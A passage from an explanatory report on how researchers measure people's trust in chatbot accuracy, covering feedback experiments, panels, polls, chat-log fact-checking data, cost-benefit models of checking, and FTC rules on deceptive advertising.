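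Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. One error had no statistically clear effect. After five, people's bets did not recover, averaging 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it. But their judgements of when to believe the system improved over the same period, from 86% correct to 90%, almost as good as those of people who had seen no confident errors.

The bets recovered less than a running count of the system's successes would have. Outside the five errors, the system was right 70% of the time, so its overall accuracy would have been about 47% by question 15 and 64% by question 60. But participants were betting on their own judgement, and someone who was sure an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. The bets therefore measured how well people thought they could judge the system's answers, which is related to their belief about its accuracy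 but not the same. The researchers describe the damage as long-term, but the experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it did not measure how people would feel the next day.

People also say they would resent a confident error. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users, who generally thought a wrong answer with a high confidence label would be a serious problem. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Another said that a low-confidence label would at least have warned him. These reactions were to imagined situations, and people who say they will give up a useful tool often keep using it.

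### Trust during an afternoon's writing

Many chatbot tasks have no correct answer to show the user. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each new request and at the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to "support you in completing this writing task". Nobody told them whether its suggestions were good.

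Trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per exchange, or about half a point over a typical session of four or five exchanges. The average hides the fact that most people's trust hardly changed:

| Course of the trust ratings | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Stayed within one point of the first rating | 76.5% |
| Ended at least two points higher | 15.6% |
| Fell by at least two points, then recovered | 5.3% |
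| Rose by at least two points, then fell back | 1.7% |
| Ended at least two points lower | 1.0% |

Participants whose trust rose started at 4.0 on average, while those whose trust was stable started at about 6.0. Park and colleagues conclude that trust grows mainly in people who begin with little of it. The scale makes this result almost inevitable, since someone who starts at 6 or 7 cannot go up by two points. Participants also saw their previous rating when giving a new one, which may have encouraged them to repeat it.

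With each of the same exchanges, people's confidence that they could write the essay on their own fell by about 0.12 points. Rising trust in a writing assistant may therefore partly reflect a feeling of needing it. The question was about support, and a person can find a model very supportive without knowing how many of its factual claims are true.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Most of what these experiments show about learning depends on participants finding out whether the AI was right, which users at home may never do. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included a confidence label or sources, which slightly changed how people rated the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

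Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without it. In their experiments, people answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people on the fifth.

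Jones and colleagues found that when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the previously helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the previously unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. Participants were therefore less likely to notice errors on their own than people asking about their own jobs would be.

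Biswas and colleagues say they gave immediate feedback to isolate how people learn from it. They acknowledge that not every use of AI has an outcome users can verify, but point out that many widely used applications do. For example, a programmer quickly finds out if a chatbot's code doesn't run. But a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may take them, feel fine and never learn that the answer was wrong.

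Users can also get feedback by checking answers themselves. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most check answers at least some of the time. But they check selectively, which can distort the record they learn from. Suppose Ruth, who still expects 80% of answers to be right, with a strength of 10, gets 100 answers, of which 70 are right. She checks the 20 that look most doubtful and finds that ten are wrong. The other 20 errors are among the 80 answers she didn't check.

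If she had checked every answer, the Beta–Bernoulli rule would put her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy at (8 + 70)/110, or 71%. If she learns only from the answers she checked, her estimate is (8 + 10)/30, or 60%. If she assumes that every unchecked answer was right, it is (8 + 90)/110, or 89%. The chatbot's actual accuracy was 70%, so under the same rule she can end up 10 points too pessimistic or 19 points too optimistic, depending on how she treats the answers she didn't check.

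## How beliefs change over months and years

The feedback experiments followed people's beliefs for an afternoon at most. Over months and years, companies replace the models behind their chatbots, some users leave and others join. The average belief among users can therefore rise without anybody changing their mind. Researchers have followed opinion over longer periods in four ways:

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
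|---|---|---|
| Panel, which questions the same people more than once | Who changed their mind, and by how much | People drop out, and answering once can affect later answers |
| Repeated cross-section, which puts the same question to a fresh sample each time | How opinion in a whole population has moved | It can't show which people changed |
| Diary or interview study | The reasons people give for changing | It has too few participants to show how common a change is |
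| Analysis of public posts | When the tone of a discussion shifted, even before anyone planned a study | It counts posts rather than people |

### Panels of the same users

*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) followed students in the Netherlands for eight months during ChatGPT's first year. Of the 420 who received the first questionnaire, 355 had used ChatGPT for their studies. Eight months later, 244 of them answered the questions again, and 222 of these were still students. Their average trust in ChatGPT had fallen from 3.84 to 3.08 on a seven-point scale, and their use of it from 3.67 to 3.05. Students whose trust fell further tended to cut their use more.

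The same 222 people answered both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the fall. But we don't know whether they came to think ChatGPT was wrong more often. The trust questions came from research on mobile payments, and nobody measured the accuracy of the answers the students got.

The heavier users at the start of the study tended to be the lighter users at the end, with a correlation of −0.25 between the two surveys. This is unusual, because people who use a product more than others in spring normally still do so in autumn. The published averages and test statistics imply a weaker reversal for trust, with a correlation of about −0.13. For the study's other two scales they imply normal positive correlations, between 0.3 and 0.4, so the researcher probably didn't mix up the respondents. Perhaps the keenest students really were the most disappointed. An error in the data is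 also possible, which makes the fall in trust less certain than it looks.

Newer panels are larger but much shorter. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. About 10% of the 1,107 people who completed the first session dropped out, leaving 992 in the results. Their ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, and the rise was about the same whether or not the chatbot had any personal information about them. Relationship advice has no set of correct answers, so these ratings can't be compared with the chatbot's accuracy.

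A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since June 2025 and one general web search found no panel study that asked the same people repeatedly over months to estimate a chatbot's accuracy numerically. Neither search was exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

### The same question to fresh samples

The best repeated question about reliability comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports three measurements of how confident American adults are that information from AI chatbots or search results "is reliable and factual".

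| Date | People polled | Extremely or very confident | Somewhat confident | Not very or not at all confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,017 | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| July–August 2024 | 1,019 | 5% | 30% | 64% |
| July–August 2026 | 1,036 | 9% | 41% | 49% |

The last column fell by 15 points between 2024 and 2026. The latest poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, which makes the margin for a difference between two such polls about 6 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the fall. Answers to another question are consistent with this change. In 2026, 16% thought that results from AI chat programs were always or often based on factual information, up from 8% in the 2024 poll that Fortune reported, which appears to have used the same wording.

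People became more confident in chatbots' reliability even though their attitudes to AI in general worsened. AP-NORC also found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good to society rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, and Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI became more negative in 2026 after improving for two years. A pollster who used general attitudes to estimate beliefs about reliability would have got the direction of change wrong.

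Quinnipiac University (2026) found no increase in trust over a shorter period. The share of American adults who thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. Over the same 11 months, the share who had used AI tools for research rose from 37% to 51%. The Decoder covered the poll under the headline *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, but the article itself calls the trust figures "virtually unchanged".

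The two polls don't necessarily conflict. Most of the rise that AP-NORC found could have come before April 2025 or after March 2026. The wording may also explain the difference, since Quinnipiac asked about "AI" in general and AP-NORC mentioned chatbots and search results.

Trust was also flat in an earlier comparison across seven countries. Greussing, Guenther and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns*, surveyed 4,320 people in the summer of 2023 and a separate sample of 4,449 a year later. The share who used ChatGPT to look up scientific information rose from 9% to 19%, while average trust in generative AI stayed at 3.4 out of 5. The trust score combined ten statements about integrity and good intentions as well as reliability.

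Among people who used ChatGPT for science, trust rose by 0.3 points in Israel and fell by 0.2 in South Korea between 2023 and 2024. The South Korean group also scored higher in 2024 on a short test about the quality of AI-generated information, so people there may have become more cautious as they learned about its limits. But the share of the sample using ChatGPT for science grew from 9% to 19%, so probably at least half of the 2024 users had not used it for science in 2023. Greussing and colleagues list the lack of panel data among their study's limitations.

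Trust in AI tools has fallen among software developers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an annual survey that drew more than 49,000 responses in 2025. *Survey* (Rowe, 2025) reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 43% a year earlier, while the share using or planning to use them rose from 76% to 84%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also quotes a Stack Overflow analysis that found a fall in trust from 40% to 29%. The two sets of figures may cover different groups of respondents, but both show a drop of about 10 points.

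Rowe writes that developers trust the tools less as they gain experience with them. That may be true, but the survey compares different groups of respondents, so the fall in trust could also have come from sceptical developers who started using AI because their employers expected it.

Some repeated surveys do not track beliefs about chatbot reliability. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) draws on daily surveys of whether people trust AI brands "to do the right thing", which measure trust in the maker. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) repeated its questions about use three times in 2025 but asked about trust in AI information only once.

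### Interviews and diaries

Studies with open-ended questions can show how an individual's opinion develops. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) recruited 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 who had little experience of My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The participants used it as they liked for four weeks in 2024 and answered written questions after one week, halfway through and at the end. Twenty-five completed all three rounds.

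Participants' trust in the chatbot changed in different ways. Some began to find it more natural to use and discovered new purposes for it, while others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies or advertising. Several said they would stop using it after the study. Average trust ratings might have shown no change, because the increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

Many participants trusted My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for some tasks and not for others. One was pleased with its carbonara recipe, while another used it only for ideas because "You can't verify that what she is saying is correct." People who treated My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, and those who treated it as a social companion were more tolerant of imprecise answers. The same mistake could therefore lower one person's trust and leave another's unchanged. The researchers found participants through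 their own contacts, so the study can't show how common each reaction is among Snapchat's users.

Diaries record opinions closer to the event but take more effort to complete. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of an AI assistant for doctors, 28 physicians were supposed to rate the assistant on five days. Of these, 27 rated it on the first day, 20 on the second, and only ten on all five. Those ten did not significantly change their ratings of the time it saved or its help with decisions. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large change, and doctors who found the assistant useless may have been the first to stop filling in the diary.

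### Public posts

Researchers can also analyze what people wrote at the time. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI* describes an analysis of more than 230,000 posts from 39 AI-related Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31% of the posts expressed trust in generative AI, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither. The balance changed little over the period, though trust rose modestly around several product releases in 2023 and distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference late that year. Personal experience was the most common reason for either view.

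In an earlier version of the study, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) paid people to label 2,987 posts, with five people reading each one. The labelers agreed modestly, with a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discarding the most disputed posts, the researchers tested language models as classifiers, and the best model matched the human labels on roughly three-quarters of the test posts. That accuracy is enough to detect a large swing in opinion, but a shift of two or three points in one month could easily be noise.

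A larger problem is that the analysis counts posts rather than people. It counts a programmer thirty times if he posts thirty complaints about a new model, and it leaves out Ruth, who has never posted about her chatbot. A product release also attracts enthusiasts who want to discuss it, so the share of trusting posts could rise even if no regular member of the community had changed their mind.

### Five reasons why an average moves

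Because models improve, users' confidence in a chatbot can rise even as they go from overestimating it to underestimating it. Suppose users expect a chatbot to get 70% of a set of questions right and it gets 60%. Two years later, they expect 75% and it gets 85%. Their confidence has risen by five points, but their belief error has gone from +10 points to −10. The rise in confidence that AP-NORC found could have accompanied a change like this, or the opposite, because nobody measured the chatbots' accuracy on a matching set of questions.

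Disappointed users leave. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom half believe it is right 90% of the time and half believe 50%. The average is 70%. If 25 of the doubters quit, the average among the remaining 75 is

$$\frac{50 \times 90 + 25 \times 50}{75} \approx 77$$

The average has risen by almost seven points although nobody changed their mind. This effect can mislead anyone who surveys only current users. It can't explain the AP-NORC result, because that poll covers all adults, including those who have given up chatbots.

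Panels can lose people who stop using the chatbot or stop answering the survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of well-being, surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who no longer used chatbots. The researchers kept those 108 in their main analysis and adjusted statistically for the 743 people who had not returned. If they had followed up only current users, they would have lost about a quarter of the people they reached.

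Newcomers differ from earlier users, and there are many of them. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT in July 2023 and 34% in early 2025, so nearly half of those who had tried it by 2025 had not done so by July 2023. (Pew's 2026 figure of 44% isn't comparable, because that survey asked whether people "ever use" ChatGPT, which excludes those who tried it once and gave up.) If 50 newcomers who believe the chatbot is right 60% of the time join the 75 remaining users in the example, the average falls back to 70%. A pollster would report no change, although 25 of the original 100 users had left and 50 new ones had joined.

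The change in the average belief among users, from $\bar{B}_1$ to $\bar{B}_2$, can be split into three parts:

$$\bar{B}_2 - \bar{B}_1 = \underbrace{(\bar{S}_2 - \bar{S}_1)}_{\text{changed minds}} + \underbrace{(\bar{S}_1 - \bar{B}_1)}_{\text{departures}} + \underbrace{(\bar{B}_2 - \bar{S}_2)}_{\text{arrivals}}$$

Here $\bar{S}_1$ and $\bar{S}_2$ are the average beliefs at the first and second surveys among people who were users both times. In the example, the first part is zero, departures add 6.7 points and arrivals subtract 6.7. A repeated cross-section gives only the total. To calculate the three parts, researchers need a panel to identify the people who stayed and a fresh sample to find the newcomers.

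News coverage can change how much people trust chatbots. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. People who had seen language models presented as tools then rated their trust in the models' output at 4.77 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for those who had seen them presented as companions. The average for people who saw no video was in between. The models were the same, and nobody had gained any experience of using them. The effect of a single video may fade within days, but news coverage can repeat the same message for months.

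Repeated questioning changes people's answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. If an interviewer asks Ruth in January how often her chatbot is right, she may start checking its answers and by June know more about its accuracy than people who were never asked. Being asked again may also suggest to people that something should have changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants thought a text classification system had become more accurate over several rounds, although it had not. Repeated questioning could explain this, but so could growing familiarity with the system. The study by Akbulut and colleagues can't separate the two explanations either, because everyone in it both used the chatbot and rated it every day.

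### A panel matched to measured accuracy

To separate these causes, researchers would have to survey the same people about the same set of questions in every wave, and measure the chatbots' accuracy on those questions each time.

Researchers could start with a random sample of adults that includes people who don't use chatbots, and keep interviewing participants who start or stop using them. The question set might contain 400 items on subjects such as health, news and household arithmetic. At each wave, participants would see a few examples from each subject and estimate how many out of 100 similar questions their usual chatbot would answer correctly. In the same week, the researchers would put all 400 questions to each of those chatbots, using the participants' settings. They could then calculate each participant's belief error at every wave by comparing the estimates with the chatbot's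 actual accuracy. If a participant switches products between waves, the researchers should use the new product's accuracy and record the switch, so they don't mistake a difference between products for a change in the old one.

A panel can also detect smaller changes than two fresh samples of the same size. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of σ at each wave and a correlation of ρ between waves, the standard error of the average change among *n* people is

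$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 1.1 points for a panel with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, and about 1.8 points for fresh samples, where ρ is zero. The panel loses this advantage if the correlation is close to zero or negative, as it was for trust among the Dutch students.

Keeping the questions fixed creates two problems. Correct answers can change, so the researchers would have to revise the answer key before each wave. Greussing and colleagues, for example, had to update a statement about AI that had been accurate in 2023. The researchers would also have to keep most of the questions secret. Otherwise, a developer might include them in a model's training data, and the model's accuracy on them would then rise faster than its accuracy on the questions people really ask.

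Every wave should include a fresh sample alongside the panel, to cover newcomers and reveal the effects of repeated questioning. Spreading the interviews over several weeks would help measure the effects of news, because some participants would answer just before a major story and others just after.

Comparing heavy and light users within the panel would not show whether using a chatbot makes people's beliefs more accurate, because people choose how much to use it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from a four-week study of well-being, in which people who used a chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the amount of use, so people who were already doing badly may have used it more. To test the effect of experience on beliefs, researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the light users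 to ask their chatbot ten questions a day.

Each of the five causes would leave a different trace in the data:

| Cause | What the researchers would see |
|---|---|
| Models improve | Measured accuracy rises on the same questions |
| Disappointed users leave | People who quit had given lower estimates than those who stayed |
| Newcomers differ | New users give different estimates from long-standing users interviewed in the same week |
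| News shifts opinion | Estimates jump after a major story while measured accuracy stays the same |
| Repeated questioning changes answers | Panel members give different estimates from similar people answering for the first time |

In the example of the 100 users, the interviewers would go back to the 25 doubters who had quit. If they still believed the chatbot was right half the time, the average for the original 100 would still be 70%, and the researchers would know that the rise to 77% among current users came entirely from the doubters quitting.

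## What behaviour reveals about belief

Surveys and panels depend on what people say, and people may round their answers, guess, or leave a slider at its starting position. Behaviour seems to avoid this problem because researchers can observe it without asking questions. If Ruth copies a train time from her chatbot into her diary without checking the timetable, she apparently believes it. Chatbot companies also hold records of millions of conversations, far more than any pollster could collect.

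But Ruth may have skipped the timetable because she was sure of the answer, because another train leaves ten minutes later, or because the railway's website is slow. A researcher who sees only that she didn't check can't tell these reasons apart. Someone reading only the chatbot's logs can't even tell whether she checked, since she could have opened the timetable on her phone.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

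In a proposed policy statement in July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission said that consumers accept AI outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time", as quoted by the law firm Steptoe. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the Commission took this widely repeated figure from a Forbes column, which cited research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

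That research is almost certainly Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which looked for 11 signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. A Claude model read each conversation and marked each behaviour as present or absent. It marked "checks facts and claims that matter" as present in 8.7% of conversations, and "over 90%" presumably refers to the remaining 91.3%. But Anthropic did not report that people accepted the answers in those conversations.

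The 8.7% is a share of conversations, whereas the Commission's wording suggests a share of answers and PPC Land's article describes a share of users. These shares can be very different. If ten people each have ten conversations and check something in only one, 10% of the conversations contain a check, but all ten people have checked something. The share of answers checked could be lower than 8.7%, because a conversation with 20 answers counts as checked if the user checks one.

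Many conversations may also contain nothing to check, such as a request for a birthday poem. If only 30% of the conversations included a factual claim that mattered, users would have visibly checked facts in 29% of those. Anthropic doesn't give the real proportion. It also kept only conversations with several turns, so the sample probably misses many people who ask one factual question and leave.

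Users who doubt an answer may respond without checking its facts. They questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations and pointed out that it might lack context in 20.3%. Between 20% and 45% of conversations included fact-checking or at least one of these behaviours, depending on how much the three overlap. In a separate analysis of people seeking guidance, Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. A user could easily disagree with advice about whether to forgive a friend, even though it would be hard to fact-check.

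### What the log can't see

The largest gap in the data is checking that users do outside the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that users may compare an answer with what they already know, run code, or show a draft to a colleague without mentioning it to Claude. Visible fact-checking was rarer in conversations that produced something like a document or an app (5.5%) than in others (9.2%). People may have been less careful with polished work, or they may have checked it elsewhere. Running code, for example, tests it better than asking Claude whether it is correct, but only the question appears in the conversation.

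For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had registered for the company's courses. About 51% described checking Claude's work against something external, such as source documents, their own data, another person or a second AI. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's recommendations. The interviewees were mostly experienced users who had volunteered to talk about their work, so the 51% is weak evidence about chatbot users in general. It also can't be compared directly with the 8.7%, because it is a share of people rather than conversations. But the interviews show that much checking happens outside the chat and so wouldn't appear in a chat log.

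The labels in a log can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a project in which outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each of roughly 250,000 conversations. The answers were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to find mistakes. In an appendix, Anthropic warns that Claude will make a judgment even with almost no evidence. If asked about users' attitudes to running, for example, it might label someone who wants book recommendations as disliking exercise. The fact-checking classifier had the option of answering "absent", which reduces this problem, but Anthropic's report gives no error rate for it.

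### When a check is worth its cost

Even a perfect record of checking would not reveal what people believe, because checking also depends on the stakes and the effort involved. Let *b* be a person's belief that an answer is right, *L* the loss if she acts on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check always catches an error in time, and she cares only about her average loss, she should check when

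$$(1-b)\,L > c$$

Suppose checking a chatbot's answer takes time and effort worth $1. A user who believes that 95% of answers are right, and would lose $10 from a wrong one, expects to lose 50 cents by not checking. A user who believes that only 60% are right, but would lose just $2, expects to lose 80 cents. Both expected losses are below $1, so both users skip the check. A log would record the same behaviour for both, although their beliefs differ by 35 percentage points.

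Rearranging the formula shows that a person should check when *b* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. The table gives this threshold for several losses, still with a checking cost of $1.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Checks if belief is below | What skipping the check implies |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Never checks | Nothing about belief |
| $2 | 50% | Belief of at least 50% |
| $10 | 90% | Belief of at least 90% |
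| $100 | 99% | Belief of at least 99% |

Skipping a check is strong evidence of confidence only if a mistake would be serious compared with the effort of checking. For casual questions, it is compatible with almost any belief about the chatbot's reliability. Anthropic teaches its users to "verify in proportion to the stakes", and people who follow that advice will leave most trivial answers unchecked whatever they believe.

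Checks can also miss errors. If Ruth has only a 50% chance of recognising an error when she checks, a check is worth half as much to her. With a loss of $10, she should check only if her belief is below 80%, instead of 90%. If she thinks 85% of answers are right, she should therefore check if she is an expert who would catch any error, but not if she is a beginner who would catch half of them. Difficulty recognising errors may be common. In Anthropic's interviews, 62 people named something that made it hard to judge Claude's work, and the most frequent obstacle was a lack of expertise rather than a lack of time. Some people without technical training said they couldn't tell good code from bad. Beginners may therefore check less than experts even if they trust the chatbot no more.

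Experiments that count how often people accept wrong answers also need information about how much effort it would take people to work out the answer themselves. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* describes research in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Those who accepted it may have been convinced, or they may have doubted it but found the problem too much trouble to solve themselves.

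### Less trust, same reliance

Some studies have recorded both what people say about an AI and what they do with its output. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail*, an interface that breaks a language model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches them to evidence in the papers. It points out unsupported claims and any claims in the papers that the answer omits. The 26 participants, all researchers, questioned a model about papers and then edited text it had written. Each did one task with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that only cited sources.

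After using PaperTrail, participants reported trusting the model significantly less, but they relied on its text about as much as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept relying on the model to avoid a mentally demanding task. Participants liked the idea of seeing the evidence for each claim, but found the interface cluttered, especially when they had limited time.

Behaviour may also stay the same because a participant's trust can fall without reaching the threshold at which she would start checking answers. If she checks only when her belief that the model is right is below 90%, a fall from 97% to 92% should not change what she does. Mistakes in an experimental task also have little consequence for her, which makes the threshold low. The same drop in trust might change her behaviour if she were using the answers in a paper under her own name.

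The measure of reliance also has weaknesses. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the edited version, adjusted for length. They treated a small distance as heavy reliance. But a researcher who checked every sentence and found no errors would change nothing, and so would be counted as relying heavily on the model. Changing "significant" to "not significant" reverses a finding with only four insertions, while rewriting a paragraph for style can take hundreds of edits without correcting any errors. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in reliance.

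### What people say about their own checking

People's descriptions of their own habits can be inconsistent. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, analysed written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of ChatGPT's mistakes. Some who said they verified everything also described accepting summaries uncritically. These were answers to an online survey, so nobody observed what people actually did. The inconsistency is understandable, because checking a summary properly means reading the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. People may also not think of a summary as containing facts that need checking.

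One participant had used ChatGPT for many summaries and lost trust in it when she saw an example of an invented answer in the survey. She wondered whether she would stop using it altogether. The survey ended there, so we don't know whether she did.

Some people seem to factor the stakes into how much they say they trust a chatbot. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. He was probably describing how willing he was to act without checking, since a chatbot's answer doesn't become less likely to be right when more depends on it. Important questions may be harder, but he didn't give that as his reason. About 11% of participants said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. If a pollster treated such answers as beliefs about reliability, the results would also reflect the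 stakes people had in mind.

Ryser and colleagues also cite surveys on whether people check AI output. In one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In another, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. These figures are shares of people, unlike the 8.7% from Claude's logs, but they depend on how well respondents remember their habits and on what each considers "verifying".

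### Errors people don't notice

People may overlook a mistake without ever deciding whether to check for one. In the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, participants who had learned how the system worked found it easier to use and tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions. The researchers suggest that these participants may have trusted the system too much because they felt they understood it.

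Accepting a flawed suggestion is, on its own, weak evidence of what a person believes about it. Rismani and colleagues had expected people who understood the system to accept more suggestions and then correct them, which would be a sensible way to work under time pressure. But the extra errors in these people's finished letters show that they had not corrected enough of the suggestions. The record of accepted suggestions could not rule out the explanation that people were fixing them afterwards, but adding the finished text did.

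The missed errors still don't show what participants believed. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes because these are easy to recognise and fix, so checking for them took only a few seconds of careful reading and no outside source. Someone who missed one may have thought the assistant never made such mistakes, or may have known that it did but been concentrating on describing their last job. The experimenters could have distinguished these explanations by asking before the task how many suggestions out of 100 would contain an error. Someone who answered "none" had the wrong belief about the assistant, while someone who answered "20" and still missed the errors had a problem with attention.

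### Recording stakes and costs beside beliefs

Behaviour reveals much more about belief when researchers control the cost of checking an answer and the loss from accepting a wrong one. They could show participants a series of chatbot answers, ask how likely each is to be right, and offer a reliable check for $1, while randomly varying the loss for accepting a wrong answer. Suppose Ruth considers several answers equally reliable, but skips the check when a mistake would cost her $4 and buys it when a mistake would cost $10. Her choices imply that she believes each answer has between a 75% and 90% chance of being right, which would be consistent with a stated estimate of 80%.

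If Ruth says she is 80% confident but skips the check at $10, she is acting as if she were at least 90% confident. She may have understated her confidence, or she may want to avoid the trouble of checking as well as the price. The researchers could test this by making the check free and instant for some answers. Anyone with real doubt should then accept it, so if Ruth still declines, neither the price nor the trouble can be the reason. Like the bids for the diagram tool, these choices reveal a belief only to the extent that nothing else affects them. A cautious person may buy checks she doesn't expect to need, which the researchers can see if they also ask for her estimate.

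In the project with outside researchers, a team at Stanford University found that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. That sample came from April and May 2026 and the fact-checking figure from January, so the two results can't show how often people check when the stakes are high. To find out, a company could label both the stakes and any visible checks in the same conversations. It could also ask a random sample of users a day later whether they had checked the answer anywhere else and how likely they had thought it was to be right.

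The answers would affect what the company should do next. Suppose two users each act on a chatbot's claim about a tax deadline without checking it, and the chatbot is right about such deadlines 70% of the time. One user thinks it is right 98% of the time, and she might check the tax office's website if she learned the real figure. The other already believes the figure is 70%, but he skips the check because searching the website takes him 20 minutes. He would learn nothing new from another warning that AI can make mistakes, but a direct link to the right page would let him check in a few seconds.

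## How advertising law finds out what consumers think they were told

A user who thinks a chatbot is right 98% of the time may have got that idea from her own experience, from friends or from the company's advertising. Measuring the error in her belief shows how wrong she is, but not whether the company misled her. American regulators and courts often face this kind of question, because an advertisement can leave people with a false belief even if every sentence in it is true. To answer it, researchers show the advertisement to one group of people and an altered version to another, then compare what the two groups say they were told.

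### What counts as a claim

An advertiser makes an *express claim* by stating it outright and an *implied claim* by leading people to infer it. Labels for the mouthwash Listerine once carried the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line that listed colds and sore throats among its uses. Neither line said that Listerine could prevent or cure colds by killing germs, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, concluded that the two together conveyed this.

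The FTC (1983) cites this example in its Deception Statement, a letter to Congress about how it judges such cases. It considers a message deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the point is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to find an actual victim. Two commissioners dissented. According to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, they thought the statement would protect consumers less than the older test, which asked whether a message had a "tendency and capacity to mislead".

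The *reasonable consumer* test protects advertisers from far-fetched interpretations. An American baker who sells Danish pastry is not legally deceiving the few people who may believe it all comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. The FTC also considers the audience. It would judge an advertisement offering a supposed cure to terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and a drug advertisement in a medical journal by what doctors know.

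The FTC generally ignores *puffery*, exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, such as a restaurant's boast that it has the best pizza in the world. But context can turn a boast into a claim. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" alongside other wild promises, the FTC decided that the phrase would help convince people that the antenna was better than other types.

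The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it concerns health, safety or a product's central characteristics. It examines other implied claims more carefully and may need evidence that consumers care about what is claimed, such as a higher price for products with the advertised feature. It is also slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them.

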